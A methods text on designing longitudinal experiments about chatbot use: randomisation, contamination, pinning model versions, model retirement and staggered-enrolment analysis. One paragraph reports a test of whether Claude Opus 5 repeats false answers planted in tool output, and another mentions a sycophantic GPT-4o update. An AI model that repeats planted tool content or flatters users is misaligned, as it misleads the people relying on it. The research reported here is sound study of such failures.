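A control group can be concurrent overall and still be unbalanced from week to week. Studies often recruit people over several weeks, and if a coin toss assigns each person, a larger share of the AI users than of the controls may join early by chance.

Suppose 100 people join before an update to a chatbot that both groups use, and 100 join after it. Those who join later score 3 points higher in their final survey. If 60 of the early participants are assigned to the treated group and 40 to the control group, and the later participants split the other way, the treated group's average will be 0.6 points too low relative to the control group's. A split at least that uneven among 100 people happens about 6 per cent of the time. Such imbalances average out over many experiments, but a team usually runs only one.

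Randomising in small blocks keeps the groups balanced as people join. In blocks of four, the computer assigns two of every four consecutive participants to each group, in random order, so the groups never differ by more than two people at any point during enrolment. If staff know the block size and can see earlier assignments, they can predict the last assignment in each block, so researchers often vary the size at random.

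Blocks can also balance personal characteristics. Zhao and colleagues blocked participants by how heavily they used ChatGPT and how long they had held an account, which does not by itself balance the groups by date. Researchers can balance both by forming separate blocks for each type of participant within each week.

Changing the proportion of participants assigned to each group during recruitment creates a larger problem, an imbalance that doesn't average out. A team might assign its first 200 participants equally and then, wanting more data on the AI, assign two-thirds of the next 300 to it. Two-thirds of the AI users would then be late joiners, compared with half of the controls. If late joiners score 3 points higher for any reason, the AI appears to add half a point. The team can avoid this by comparing the groups within each recruitment period and then combining the results.

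Randomizing in blocks balances start dates between the groups, but the researchers also have to survey both groups at the same times. If controls need more reminders and answer two days later than the treatment group, an event during those two days may affect only the controls' answers.

### Control participants who start using AI

*Contamination* occurs when people in the control group receive the treatment. It is hard to prevent in AI studies because participants can open a free chatbot at any moment.

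The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how hard it is to keep people from using AI, even with good enforcement. Participants in the two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake and a browser extension that blocked AI sites. The researchers could also check participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from another device. Still, 49 of the 263 people who completed the final survey, or 19 per cent, had used AI at least once when they were supposed to abstain. The researchers relied on self-reports for other AI systems used on a phone, so the true figure may be higher. These participants were in the treatment group, but a control group told to avoid AI for eight weeks would face the same temptation for four times as long.

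Contamination usually makes an effect look smaller, as in the earlier example of people who installed Claude after a news story. It can also change how the effect appears to develop over time. In the earlier study where use adds 0.5 points a week, a fifth of the controls might take up a chatbot in week 4 after a widely publicised launch. From then on, the control average would rise by 0.1 points a week, so the difference between the groups would grow by 0.4 points a week instead of 0.5. The researchers might conclude that the effect of AI begins to level off after a month, although it continues to grow at the same rate in everyone who uses it.

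Excluding control participants who start using AI can bias the results, because they chose to start. If lonely people are the most likely to try a chatbot, the remaining controls will be less lonely than the original group, and AI use will look more harmful than it is. The usual approach is an *intention-to-treat analysis*, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. It estimates the effect of being assigned to use or avoid AI, not the effect of doing so.

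Researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed their instructions. They divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in the share who received the treatment, as in the example of Italy's ChatGPT ban.

In the abstention experiment, this method would turn a reduction in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations into about 0.12 (0.10 / 0.81). That is probably too high, because the method treats anyone who sent even a single message as if they had not abstained at all. It also assumes that assignment affects loneliness only through AI use, but being paid to take part in a demanding two-week challenge might affect people in other ways.

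Dividing by a single number doesn't recover how an effect changes over time. A control participant who starts using AI in week 4 has had only four weeks of use by week 8, and may have started with a different version of the chatbot. To account for this, researchers need to know when each control participant began using AI, which system they used and how much they used it. Even then, the comparison between early and late starters is no longer randomised, because the controls chose their own starting dates.

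## Can the model be held fixed for the length of a study?

A control group without AI does not remove the effect of an update that reaches only the AI users. *Version pinning* aims to prevent such updates by keeping every AI user on the same model and configuration for the whole study. If it works, *u*(*t*), the term for changes that reach people only through the chatbot, stays at zero. As long as outside events affect both groups equally, the difference between AI users and controls is then *f*(*s*), the effect of *s* weeks of use, even if everyone starts on the same day.

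### Five ways to supply the chatbot

How much researchers can hold fixed depends on where they get the model. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

| Source of the model | What the researchers can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The account and its settings | Weights, system prompt, routing, memory, tools, filters |
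| API, requested by an alias | Also their own chat page, system prompt and settings | The version behind the name, serving software, filters |
| API, requested by a dated snapshot | Also the weights, if the provider keeps its promise | Serving software, filters, availability |
| Open weights on a rented service | Which published weights to request | How the service compresses and runs them |
| Open weights on their own machines | Also the serving software | Hardware faults and whatever the researchers alter themselves |

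Identifying a model only by an alias can limit what a study's results show, even over a few days. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would repeat a false answer planted in a tool's output or elsewhere in the conversation. The experiment had no human participants, and Bronder fixed the wording and order of every request in advance. But Anthropic's API offered no identifier beyond the alias "claude-opus-5", so Bronder treated the date of each run as part of the unit of inference. A result from 9 August 2026 therefore describes the model Anthropic served that day and may not hold for Claude Opus 5 in general.

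When a tool gave the model a false answer, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials on 9 August and in 7 of 24 on 13 August. Two tests of the difference, both chosen after seeing the data, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.021. Chance, new item names in the prompts, the date or an unseen change in Anthropic's systems could each explain the fall. When the false answer was in an earlier message from the assistant instead, the model never repeated it on either date. The model therefore repeated the false answer more often when it came from a tool on both days, but the difference was half as large on the second. The strength of the treatment could vary in the same way during an eight-week study of people without anyone knowing.

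A dated snapshot removes some of the doubt about whether the model has changed. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) used "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", whose names include the version date. The study compared two ways of presenting the same text to a model. It kept each presentation byte-identical, but still listed "one version" of each as an assumption that the data could not test. Researchers who use a snapshot have to make a similar assumption about the provider, because the date identifies the weights they should be getting but doesn't show whether the provider has changed the software that runs them. In 2025, Anthropic's serving faults degraded answers from Sonnet 4 while its name stayed the same.

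An open-weight model run on a rented service can also change, as researchers have found by testing such services. The service may store the weights with fewer digits to save money, move them to different chips, or alter the template that wraps each message.

Researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines can keep all of this fixed. The same prompt may still produce different answers, because models usually choose words partly at random and rounding errors can depend on how many requests a machine is handling. These differences add noise, but unlike an update, they don't normally begin on a particular date and last until the end of the study.

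### What else has to stay the same

A fixed model can still behave differently if its *system prompt* or settings change, so researchers need to fix the prompt and every setting too. If researchers leave a setting blank, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change it. Bronder set the reasoning effort to high but did not set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, so Anthropic's default applied.

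A study can randomize a model setting and still keep the range of possible values fixed. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write stories about how a policy might affect their own lives. For each suggested phrase, the system draws a new temperature between 0.5 and 1.2. Suggestions vary between requests, but the temperature range is the same on every date. The system also keeps its scenario, model names and instructions in a single text file, which makes the configuration easy to archive.

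Calendar events can still affect a pinned model's answers through tools and search. A model with live web search will give different answers after an election even if its weights haven't changed. Researchers can switch search off or have the model search a stored collection of pages.

Many system prompts include today's date, so the model may bring up Christmas in December or exams in June. Fixing the date removes this variation, but a chatbot given a July date will confuse participants in November. Meta's standard template for its open-weight model Llama 3.1 sets the date to 26 July 2024 unless the operator supplies another. For most studies of loneliness or dependence, it is probably best to leave the date out and let participants mention it.

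A chatbot's *memory* grows as people talk to it, but researchers can fix the rule by which it grows. In half of the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot could draw on summaries of each participant's earlier conversations. A program summarised every conversation and then combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The chatbot's memory after ten sessions therefore depended on those sessions, not on when a company launched a feature. Researchers can also switch memory off, which makes the treatment steadier but less like the products people use.

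Participants can also change the treatment by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues made their chatbots warm or cold with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it processes a conversation, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction. If they had used a system prompt instead, a participant might have told a cold chatbot to talk like a close friend. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models that relied on a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This test used stronger steering than the experiment, so participants may have had somewhat more influence than the simulation suggests.

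### Two month-long trials

The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues both lasted four weeks, but they sit near opposite ends of the table.

Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app. A companion report by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, explains that participants received accounts created for the study and preconfigured for their group. Everyone therefore began with an empty chat history, so differences in earlier use could not complicate the launch of a memory feature. Memory and custom instructions (a user's standing requests about how ChatGPT should answer) were both switched on. In a future study, Phang and colleagues would either require participants to personalise the chatbot or forbid it.

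OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name. The trial had finished by March 2025, when Fang and colleagues published their results, so neither the expanded memory nor the sycophantic version of GPT-4o released the following month could have affected it. An earlier update could still have reached participants partway through the trial.

Such an update would have affected some of the trial's comparisons more than others. The participants who discussed personal topics and those who discussed impersonal ones were spread evenly across the same text and voice modes, so an update would have affected both groups alike. The two voice groups differed only in a short instruction telling the chatbot to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" or formal and composed, so an update to voice mode would have reached both. But the text group used ChatGPT's default behaviour, which OpenAI could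 have changed without changing voice mode. The comparison between text and voice is therefore more vulnerable to an update than the others, and the overall change over four weeks is the most vulnerable.

Researchers from OpenAI took part in this trial. Phang and colleagues list access to models that are not publicly available as one advantage of controlled trials. A company can, in principle, keep a group of accounts on one version while other users move to the next, which outside teams studying a consumer app cannot do.

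Kirk and colleagues instead steered the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They needed open weights because ordinary chatbot services don't let customers alter a model's internal calculations. Their experiments ran between 4 April and 25 June 2025. During that period, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory, released the sycophantic update and reversed it, but none of these changes could alter Llama's weights.

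One part of their system did depend on OpenAI, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries that served as the chatbot's memory. A change to GPT-4o could have altered the information the frozen model had about its users, but it could not have affected the main results much. Half the participants had a chatbot without memory, and memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants noticed it. (When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave average ratings of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without.) Still, a study that pins its chatbot should also pin any other model that supplies its input.

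### When the provider retires the model

Researchers can use a model snapshot only as long as the provider keeps it running. In April 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues ran an experiment in which people wrote about cuts to science funding while GPT-4o suggested phrases. By the time they ran another in August, about an attack on satellites, OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4o, so they switched to GPT-4.1-mini. They also made the system less repetitive and lengthened the text it generated to set the scene.

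In the two experiments, the system made the issue feel closer to people's own lives than an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy attitudes, measured the same way, rose from 0.16 to 0.54. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people had firmer views about science funding, but the new model could also explain it.

The team checked whether the new model was the explanation by looking at participants who had used the system to write about an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity, a task that was the same in April and August. None of their six ratings of the system differed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and four were slightly lower in August, so people did not find the new system better. This is decent evidence against the new model as the explanation, though a model can become more persuasive without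 becoming more enjoyable to use. If GPT-4o was still available, the team could have settled the question by randomly assigning some of the August participants to it.

Providers usually give notice before they retire a model, and developers tend to get more notice than app users. ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's removal in February 2026. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in its developer documentation. In 2025, OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice before shutting down a preview of GPT-4.5.

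A study that begins with no notice pending will lose its model only if a notice arrives early enough to expire before the study ends. With *N* days' notice and a study of *L* days, this can happen only in the first *L* − *N* days:

| Notice | Four-week study | Eight-week study | Eight-week study that enrols people over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | First 13 days | First 41 days | First 69 days |
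| 60 days | Never | Never | First 24 days |
| 91 days | Never | Never | Never |

Most studies of four to eight weeks can therefore finish on a snapshot if the researchers check for notices before they start. Studies that enrol people gradually or run a pilot first have less time to spare, the latter because the snapshot may be several months old when the main study begins. Replications are the most likely to lose access to their snapshot. The two experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues were only four months apart, and each participant spent just six or seven minutes writing. No provider can withdraw open weights that researchers have already downloaded.

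### Does a frozen model answer a question about the past?

Critics can argue that pinning a model protects a study's result from updates but makes it irrelevant to the models people use. GPT-4o left ChatGPT eleven months after Fang and colleagues published their findings. The models that are easiest to freeze may also be the least like those people use. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so it was nearly a year old when Kirk and colleagues finished their experiments, and, as they acknowledge, it is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

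Pinning also removes changes that users normally experience. Over months of using a chatbot, people get improvements, lose features they liked, and sometimes grieve for a character that has changed. A study without these changes may describe an experience that few people have.

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term *temporal validity* for whether a finding from one time still holds at another. He developed the idea largly with social media in mind, where the platforms and their users change quickly. Random assignment can show that a chatbot affected people in May, but it can't show that next year's chatbot will do the same, because no study can sample from the future.

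Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour towards users, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. At that rate, a frozen model would fall behind newer models by about 0.15 points during an eight-week study, but by nearly half a point in the six months between the end of Kirk and colleagues' experiments and the publication of their paper. On this measure, pinning the model therefore does little to make a study unrepresentative while it is running, and an outdated model is mainly a problem for people who use the results later. However, the average does not show sudden jumps, and models also change in ways that this scale does not measure.

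If a much better model came out in week 5, participants who encountered it elsewhere might also rate a frozen chatbot lower, and the researchers would mistake this for boredom. The results from Kirk and colleagues don't fit that pattern well, because better competitors should have lowered ratings of both the warm and cold versions. As the weeks passed, people found the warm versions less engaging, but their ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session.

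The objection that the results describe a past product also applies to studies that don't pin the model. A study that followed ChatGPT users through the spring of 2025 may cover several past versions, and the researchers may not know which ones. If a later study reaches a different result, nobody can tell whether the chatbot or the people changed. With a frozen model, researchers can at least run the old system again beside the new one.

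Researchers can also keep a result applicable for longer by varying a feature that future products will share. Kirk and colleagues compared five levels of warmth, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), with the unsteered model at 0. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about 0.28, and attachment to the chatbot peaked at 0.5. Their results suggest that slightly warmer products would create more attachment, and much warmer ones less. This prediction covers chatbots that didn't exist when the study ran, but it assumes that warmth works the same way in more capable models, which later studies would have to check.

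### One fixed system or a changing product?

Much of this disagreement goes away once researchers specify their *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate. It might be the effect of using one fixed system for eight weeks, or the effect of having access to a product for eight weeks while the company keeps changing it.

VanderWeele and Hernán, in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013), explain why the second quantity can make sense. When people receive different versions of a treatment, comparing treated and untreated people still estimates, under suitable conditions, the effect of receiving the treatment with its versions in the mix that occurred. Estimating the effect of each version is harder, because the people who received different versions must otherwise be comparable. They are not comparable if everyone starts on the same day, because people then get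 the new version only after using the old one for weeks.

Suppose an old version of a chatbot raises a user's dependence score by 0.5 points a week and a new version raises it by 0.2. For simplicity, assume that the weekly increases add up and that the switch itself has no effect.

| Eight-week study | Weeks on the old version | Weeks on the new version | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned to the old version | 8 | 0 | 4.0 |
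| Pinned to the new version | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Live product, updated after week 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Live product, updated after week 6 | 6 | 2 | 3.4 |

All four totals are correct, but they measure different things. The live totals depend on the date of the update, so they would change if the same study started two weeks earlier or later. In a real study, they would also include any effect of participants' grief or excitement about the switch, which the pinned totals would not.

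A school deciding whether to buy chatbot subscriptions wants to know the effect of access, and updates are part of that treatment because its students will receive whatever the company releases. The same applies to a regulator asking how a product affected people in a particular year.

Researchers who ask whether dependence grows with use need a fixed system. In the live study with an update after week 4, dependence rises by 0.5 points a week before the update and by 0.2 points a week after it. The effect of use appears to level off, even though dependence grows at a constant rate under each version. A fixed system also suits questions about design, such as whether a warm chatbot creates more attachment than a cold one.

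A study could estimate both quantities by randomly assigning some people to a pinned version, some to the live product and some to no AI, all over the same dates. The difference between the pinned and live groups would be the effect of the updates since the start. But the two chatbots would have to be identical on the first day, and an outside team can't copy everything in a consumer app. The company that runs the app could do such a study much more easily by holding back updates from a random group of consenting users.

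### What reporting guidelines ask for

*CONSORT-AI*, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for reporting medical trials to trials of AI systems. Under it, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used and, according to its explanatory notes, whether the version changed during the trial. *SPIRIT-AI*, a companion guideline for the protocols researchers write before a trial begins, requires them to plan how they will handle updates, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

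Both guidelines assume a medical product that stays the same, as the 2026 *Principles and Guidelines* point out. Software that reads X-rays usually has a version number that changes when the software does. A chatbot trial could comply with the wording of CONSORT-AI by reporting "GPT-4o" or "claude-opus-5", and readers still wouldn't know which system the participants had used.

The *Principles and Guidelines* name model updates during a study as a threat to *internal validity* (whether the treatment caused the observed difference) and recommend pinning the model version. They also warn that loosely specified or rapidly changing systems make results hard to apply elsewhere. Researchers should state which AI implementation their findings cover, and readers should treat a single study as evidence about that configuration, not about AI in general. Where the weights are secret, other researchers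 have to rely on records of the prompts, settings and conversations.

This advice suits studies of a fixed system better than studies of access to a changing product, where pinning the model would remove part of the treatment. Studies of access can still follow the rest of the advice. They should report when each cohort started and finished, because the product's name and those dates together are the closest available substitute for a version number.

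## How does staggered enrolment separate time in the study from the date?

In *staggered enrolment*, participants start on different dates. This helps when researchers can't hold conditions constant, either because a live product's updates are part of what they are studying or because of outside events such as an election. People who have used the chatbot for different lengths of time answer the same questionnaire in the same week, so the date can't explain a difference between them. People also reach their fourth week of use on different dates, so a difference between them at that point can't be due to how long they have used the chatbot.

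Take the earlier study in which use adds 0.5 points a week to a dependence score and an update adds 3 points from calendar week 5 on. This time, half of the participants start in calendar week 0 and half in week 4, and the researchers follow each cohort for eight weeks. Both cohorts begin at the same average score, which the table counts as zero:

| Calendar week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
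|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Late cohort | – | – | – | – | 0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

In weeks 4 to 8, both cohorts answer on the same dates, and the early cohort always scores 2 points higher. The update can't account for this gap, because nobody has it in week 4 and everybody has it from week 5. The early cohort has had four more weeks of use, so use adds 2/4 = 0.5 points a week, which is correct. A straight line through the early cohort's scores alone has a slope of 1.0 points a week, twice the correct rate.

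Comparing the cohorts at the same week of use shows the effect of the update. In weeks 1 to 4 of use, the late cohort scores 3 points higher than the early cohort did. From week 5 on, their scores match because both cohorts then have the updated chatbot.

Both results assume that the update affects new and established users equally, and there is some evidence that updates affect long-standing users more. Suppose the update adds 4 points in the early cohort and 3 in the late one. The gap between the cohorts is then 2 points in week 4 but 3 points from week 5, and an estimate from the later weeks would be that use adds 0.75 points a week. If the gap widens suddenly on one date, the update may therefore have affected the cohorts differently. It could also mean that dependence grows faster from the fifth week of use, but then the late cohort should show the same jump in calendar week 9.

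### When later joiners differ from earlier ones

The calculation also assumes that the two cohorts would have had the same scores if they had started together. If they might not, there is a third unknown. With *f* for the effect of use and *g* for the effect of the date, as before, and *h*(*c*) for whatever sets apart the people who start in week *c*, the average score is

*f*(*s*) + *g*(*t*) + *h*(*c*), where *t* = *c* + *s*

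Now choose any number *k*. Add *ks* to the effect of use, subtract *kt* from the effect of the date, and add *kc* to the difference between cohorts. The total changes by *k*(*s* − *t* + *c*), which is always zero. A straight-line trend can therefore move between use, the date and the cohorts without changing a single predicted score. These three explanations all fit the 18 scores in the table perfectly:

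| | Points per week from use | Points per week from the date, apart from the update | Lasting difference of the late cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Use has no effect | 0 | 0.5 | 2 points lower |
| Use has twice the effect | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2 points higher |

Demographers call this the *age-period-cohort problem*. They face it when they ask whether a population's views change because people age, because times change, or because one generation replaces another. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, just as exposure time is the date minus the starting date.

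Adding participants or cohorts doesn't help, because the identity holds for every one of them. However, the problem affects only straight-line trends. All three explanations include the same 3-point jump in week 5, so researchers can still detect a sudden update, but they can't isolate the slow growth they usually want to measure.

If the researchers recruit everyone first and then randomly assign each person a starting week, the cohorts differ only by chance, and a large, lasting difference between them is very unlikely. With rolling recruitment, people start when they sign up, so the cohorts may differ systematically. For example, keen volunteers may join first, or people who join during exams may be lonelier than those who joined a month earlier.

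Subtracting each person's starting score to adjust for differences between cohorts can confound time in the study with the date again. Suppose the outcome is loneliness, use adds 0.5 points a week, and the approach of winter adds 0.25 points a week for everyone. A cohort that enrols four weeks late then starts a point higher than the early cohort. If the researchers compare how much each cohort has changed since it started, the gap on any shared date is 3 points instead of 2, and use appears to add 0.75 points a week.

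Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying everyone on the same date, before the first cohort starts, and subtracting that score instead. This requires having recruited the late cohort by then. They also need to track who drops out while waiting, because if the least patient participants leave during a four-week wait, the cohorts no longer differ only by chance.

### The standard model for staggered starts

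In the stepped-wedge trials described earlier, medical researchers randomise the dates on which wards switch to a treatment. They have usually analysed these trials with a model that Hussey and Hughes proposed in 2007. It treats each score as the sum of an effect of the date, a lasting level for each ward, random noise, and a treatment effect that arrives in full when the ward switches and never changes. In a chatbot study, using this model would mean assuming that one week of use has the same effect as eight.

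Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, proved that when this assumption is false, the model's estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. The weight on the longest exposure is always negative if wards differ in their lasting levels.

Their formula also covers a study of individuals if each participant counts as a ward of one. Suppose that six cohorts start a week apart and the researchers take seven weekly measurements. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the variation in scores lies between people, as Bu and colleagues found for loneliness. If use adds 0.5 points a week, the effects and their weights are:

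| Weeks of use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Weight in the estimate | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Multiplying each effect by its weight and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.29 points. This is lower than the true six-week average of 1.75, and lower even than the effect after one week, which is 0.5.

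The estimate is so low because the model partly compares new users with people who started earlier, whose scores are still rising from continued use. The model has no term for that rise, so it counts it as an effect of the date and subtracts it from the new users' change in score.

A longer study does not solve the problem. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* proves that if the effect grows linearly and the statistical model gives each ward its own fixed level, the estimate is half the first period's effect, however long the trial lasts. Here, the estimate would be 0.25 points.

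Economists have met the same problem in *difference-in-differences* studies, which compare changes in places that adopt a policy with changes in places that do not. Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that when places adopt a policy at different times, the usual regression averages many two-group comparisons, some of which use places that already have the policy as controls. That same year, Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed estimating a separate effect for each starting cohort on each date, then averaging them. Their controls are places that have not yet adopted the policy or never will.

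A chatbot study with staggered enrolment can use people who are still waiting to start as controls. Once the last cohort has started, no controls remain unless the researchers keep a group without the chatbot until the end.

### Effects that depend on use and effects that depend on the date

Kenny and colleagues recommend a model that estimates a separate effect for each length of exposure and then averages them. They applied it to a trial that removed weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards. The standard model estimated that the removal lengthened patients' stays by about 12 per cent, while the recommended model estimated about 26 per cent.

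In a Washington State trial of treating the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections, the two models gave estimates in opposite directions. The odds ratio for infection was 0.95 in the standard model and 1.17 in the exposure-time model. Neither estimate was statistically significant, so the difference could be due to chance.

The exposure-time model has its own weakness, because it assumes that the treatment's effect doesn't depend on the date. Lee and colleagues examined what happens when researchers choose the wrong time scale. They simulated trials with 18 wards and ten periods. In one set, the effect grew from 0 to 6 points with exposure. In the other, it shrank from 6 points to 0 as the calendar advanced. They analysed both with the standard model, the exposure-time model, and a model with a separate treatment effect for each date:

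| What the effect depends on | True average | Standard model | Exposure-time model | Calendar-time model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | 2.83 | About −1.1 | Correct on average | Below zero |
| Calendar time | 1.33 | About 1.0 | Below zero | Correct on average |

The figures for the standard model follow from the formulas for its weights. The treatment never had a negative effect in these simulations, but the average estimate was negative in three of the six analyses.

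The standard model does better when effects depend on the date because, as Lee and colleagues proved, its weights are then never negative. But its confidence intervals around 1.0 were so narrow that they almost never included the true value.

Lee and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation between repeated measurements of the same ward reduces these errors, because it removes the negative weights. However, the remaining weights do not give a useful average. Kenny and colleagues calculated that, in a trial with four starting dates, the effect after one period would get 60 per cent of the weight and the effect after four periods would get none.

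The data may not show which time scale is right. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed the Australian trial, the calendar-time model had by far the best score on AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better (37,012, against 42,952 for the standard model). But the scores aren't comparable, because the models seem to have been fitted to different amounts of data. The calendar-time model can't estimate an effect for the final period, when every ward had changed over, and the published scores imply that Lee and colleagues fitted it to about 14 per cent fewer hospital stays. That alone would lower its AIC by about 14 per cent, which is roughly the gap between the two models. Lee and colleagues don't claim to know which model is right, and they advise researchers to decide in advance how the effect is likely to vary.

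Testing whether the effect changes over time is not a reliable way to choose a model either. *Adequacy radii* examines a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients in which such a test found no sign of a changing effect. The test had a 37 per cent chance of detecting changes so large that the standard model's 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true effect only about half the time.

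In an experiment on a live chatbot, the chatbot's effect may change both as people keep using it and as the model is updated. Kenny and colleagues warn that their exposure-time model fails if an outside shock in the middle of a study affects the treatment, as a model update does. If some people are still waiting for the chatbot at the time of an update, the update affects only those already using it. The exposure-time model allows only for date effects that everyone shares, so part of the update's effect would be counted as an effect of longer use.

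The analysis therefore needs one set of terms for events that reach everyone, another for changes that reach only users, and a third for exposure time. *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* defines a more general version, with a separate effect for every combination of date and exposure. Adding the effects of use and updates together, as in the two-cohort example, requires fewer estimates but assumes that an update affects everyone equally.

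### Early and late access in a proof-writing course

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, used random starting dates to study AI in a mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. After the first midterm exam, they recruited students and randomly assigned them to early or later access to a chatbot and a tool that comments on draft proofs. They had usable records for 75 students in the early group and 78 in the later group, who got access after the second midterm. These are the average marks:

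| | Early group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Homework 1–4, before anyone had access | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| Homework 5–6, when only the early group had access | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| Midterm 1, before anyone had access | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| Midterm 2, after the early group's period of access | 70.0 | 71.5 |

Without the tools, the later group's homework marks rose by 12 points and its exam marks fell by 12. The second exam may have been harder, and the later homework easier. If every student had received the tools at once, a before-and-after comparison would have made the tools appear to raise homework marks by 14 points and lower exam marks by more than 15, although most of both changes had other causes.

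After adjusting for earlier marks, Chen and colleagues estimated that early access raised homework marks by 2.56 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the exam, which students took without AI, the estimated effect was −2.47 points (−5.60 to 0.66). The true effect could be a modest loss or nothing, but a gain of even one point is unlikely.

The chatbot ran on a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, so a model update is an unlikely explanation, although the team kept working on the surrounding software throughout.

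System logs show that nobody in the later group used the study's tools early. However, the course let students use other resources for homework, and Chen and colleagues did not measure outside AI use. If many students in the later group used ChatGPT while they waited, the homework result understates how much AI help raises marks compared with no AI. It is still a fair estimate of what the study's tools added to whatever students were already using.

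This comparison shows the effect of having access, but not whether that effect grows with longer use. After the second midterm, both groups had the tools, though the early group had used them for longer. Comparing the groups' marks on later homework and the third midterm could have helped show whether the effect grows, because it would have contrasted longer and shorter exposure on the same dates.

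Chen and colleagues instead analysed how much each student used the tools after everyone had access. Every 100 additional messages to the chatbot was associated with a mark 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. Random starting dates do not remove bias from this comparison, because students chose how many messages to send and those who were struggling may have sent more.

### An exercise coach without a comparison group

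*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied a WhatsApp chatbot that encouraged inactive people to exercise. The analysis covered 13 of the 33 people who started the six-week study. It related each person's daily step count to the number of days that person had been in the study, adjusting for weekends. Daily steps rose by 69.2 with each day in the study (p = 0.001), which amounts to about 2,900 more steps a day by the end of six weeks.

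This increase is surprisingly large. A review that Li and colleagues cite found an average gain of 735 steps a day across 19 trials of older chatbots. Everyone in this study had a chatbot, so the trend could also include the effects of better weather, a new university term or the habit of counting steps. Li and colleagues also selected people who were inactive when they signed up, and some of them would probably have become more active anyway.

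The procedure also changed during the study. At first, participants could skip the questionnaire after a conversation and keep chatting beyond the planned topics. With randomly assigned starting weeks, Li and colleagues could have compared people in their fifth week with people in their first on the same dates, though 13 participants would have been far too few for a reliable answer.

The study's main comparison, between chatbot versions with different levels of empathy, is better protected from effects of the date. Each participant switched versions every week, and three groups used the versions in different orders. If the groups ran on the same dates, all three versions were in use every week, so warm weather would have affected them equally. People's intention to follow the chatbot's advice, on a five-point scale, rose 0.011 points a day faster with the most empathetic version than with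 the non-empathetic one (p = 0.031). This result also comes from 13 people, and the effects of one version may have carried over into the next week.

### Choosing the number and spacing of cohorts

A longer gap between cohorts makes the effect of use easier to detect. If use adds 0.5 points a week, cohorts that start one week apart differ by 0.5 points on any shared date, and cohorts that start four weeks apart differ by 2 points. The sample size needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the one-week gap would require 16 times as many people as the four-week gap.

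But a longer gap leaves fewer shared dates. With eight weeks of follow-up, cohorts four weeks apart share five weekly surveys, while cohorts eight weeks apart share only one. Staggering also lengthens the study, from eight weeks to 12 in the two-cohort example. The late cohort's last four weeks add nothing to the same-date comparison because the early cohort has finished.

Two cohorts also can't separate the effect of a recurring event from that of time in the study if the gap between their start dates matches the event's cycle. Suppose participants get paid every four weeks and feel better in the week of payday. If payday falls in calendar weeks 1, 5 and 9, cohorts that start in weeks 0 and 4 both reach it in their first and fifth weeks of use. The researchers can't tell an effect of payday from something that happens to users in their first and fifth weeks. A third cohort starting in week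 1 would reach the same paydays in its fourth and eighth weeks of use, so the researchers could tell the two explanations apart. Unequal gaps between cohorts are therefore better than equal ones that match a monthly cycle.

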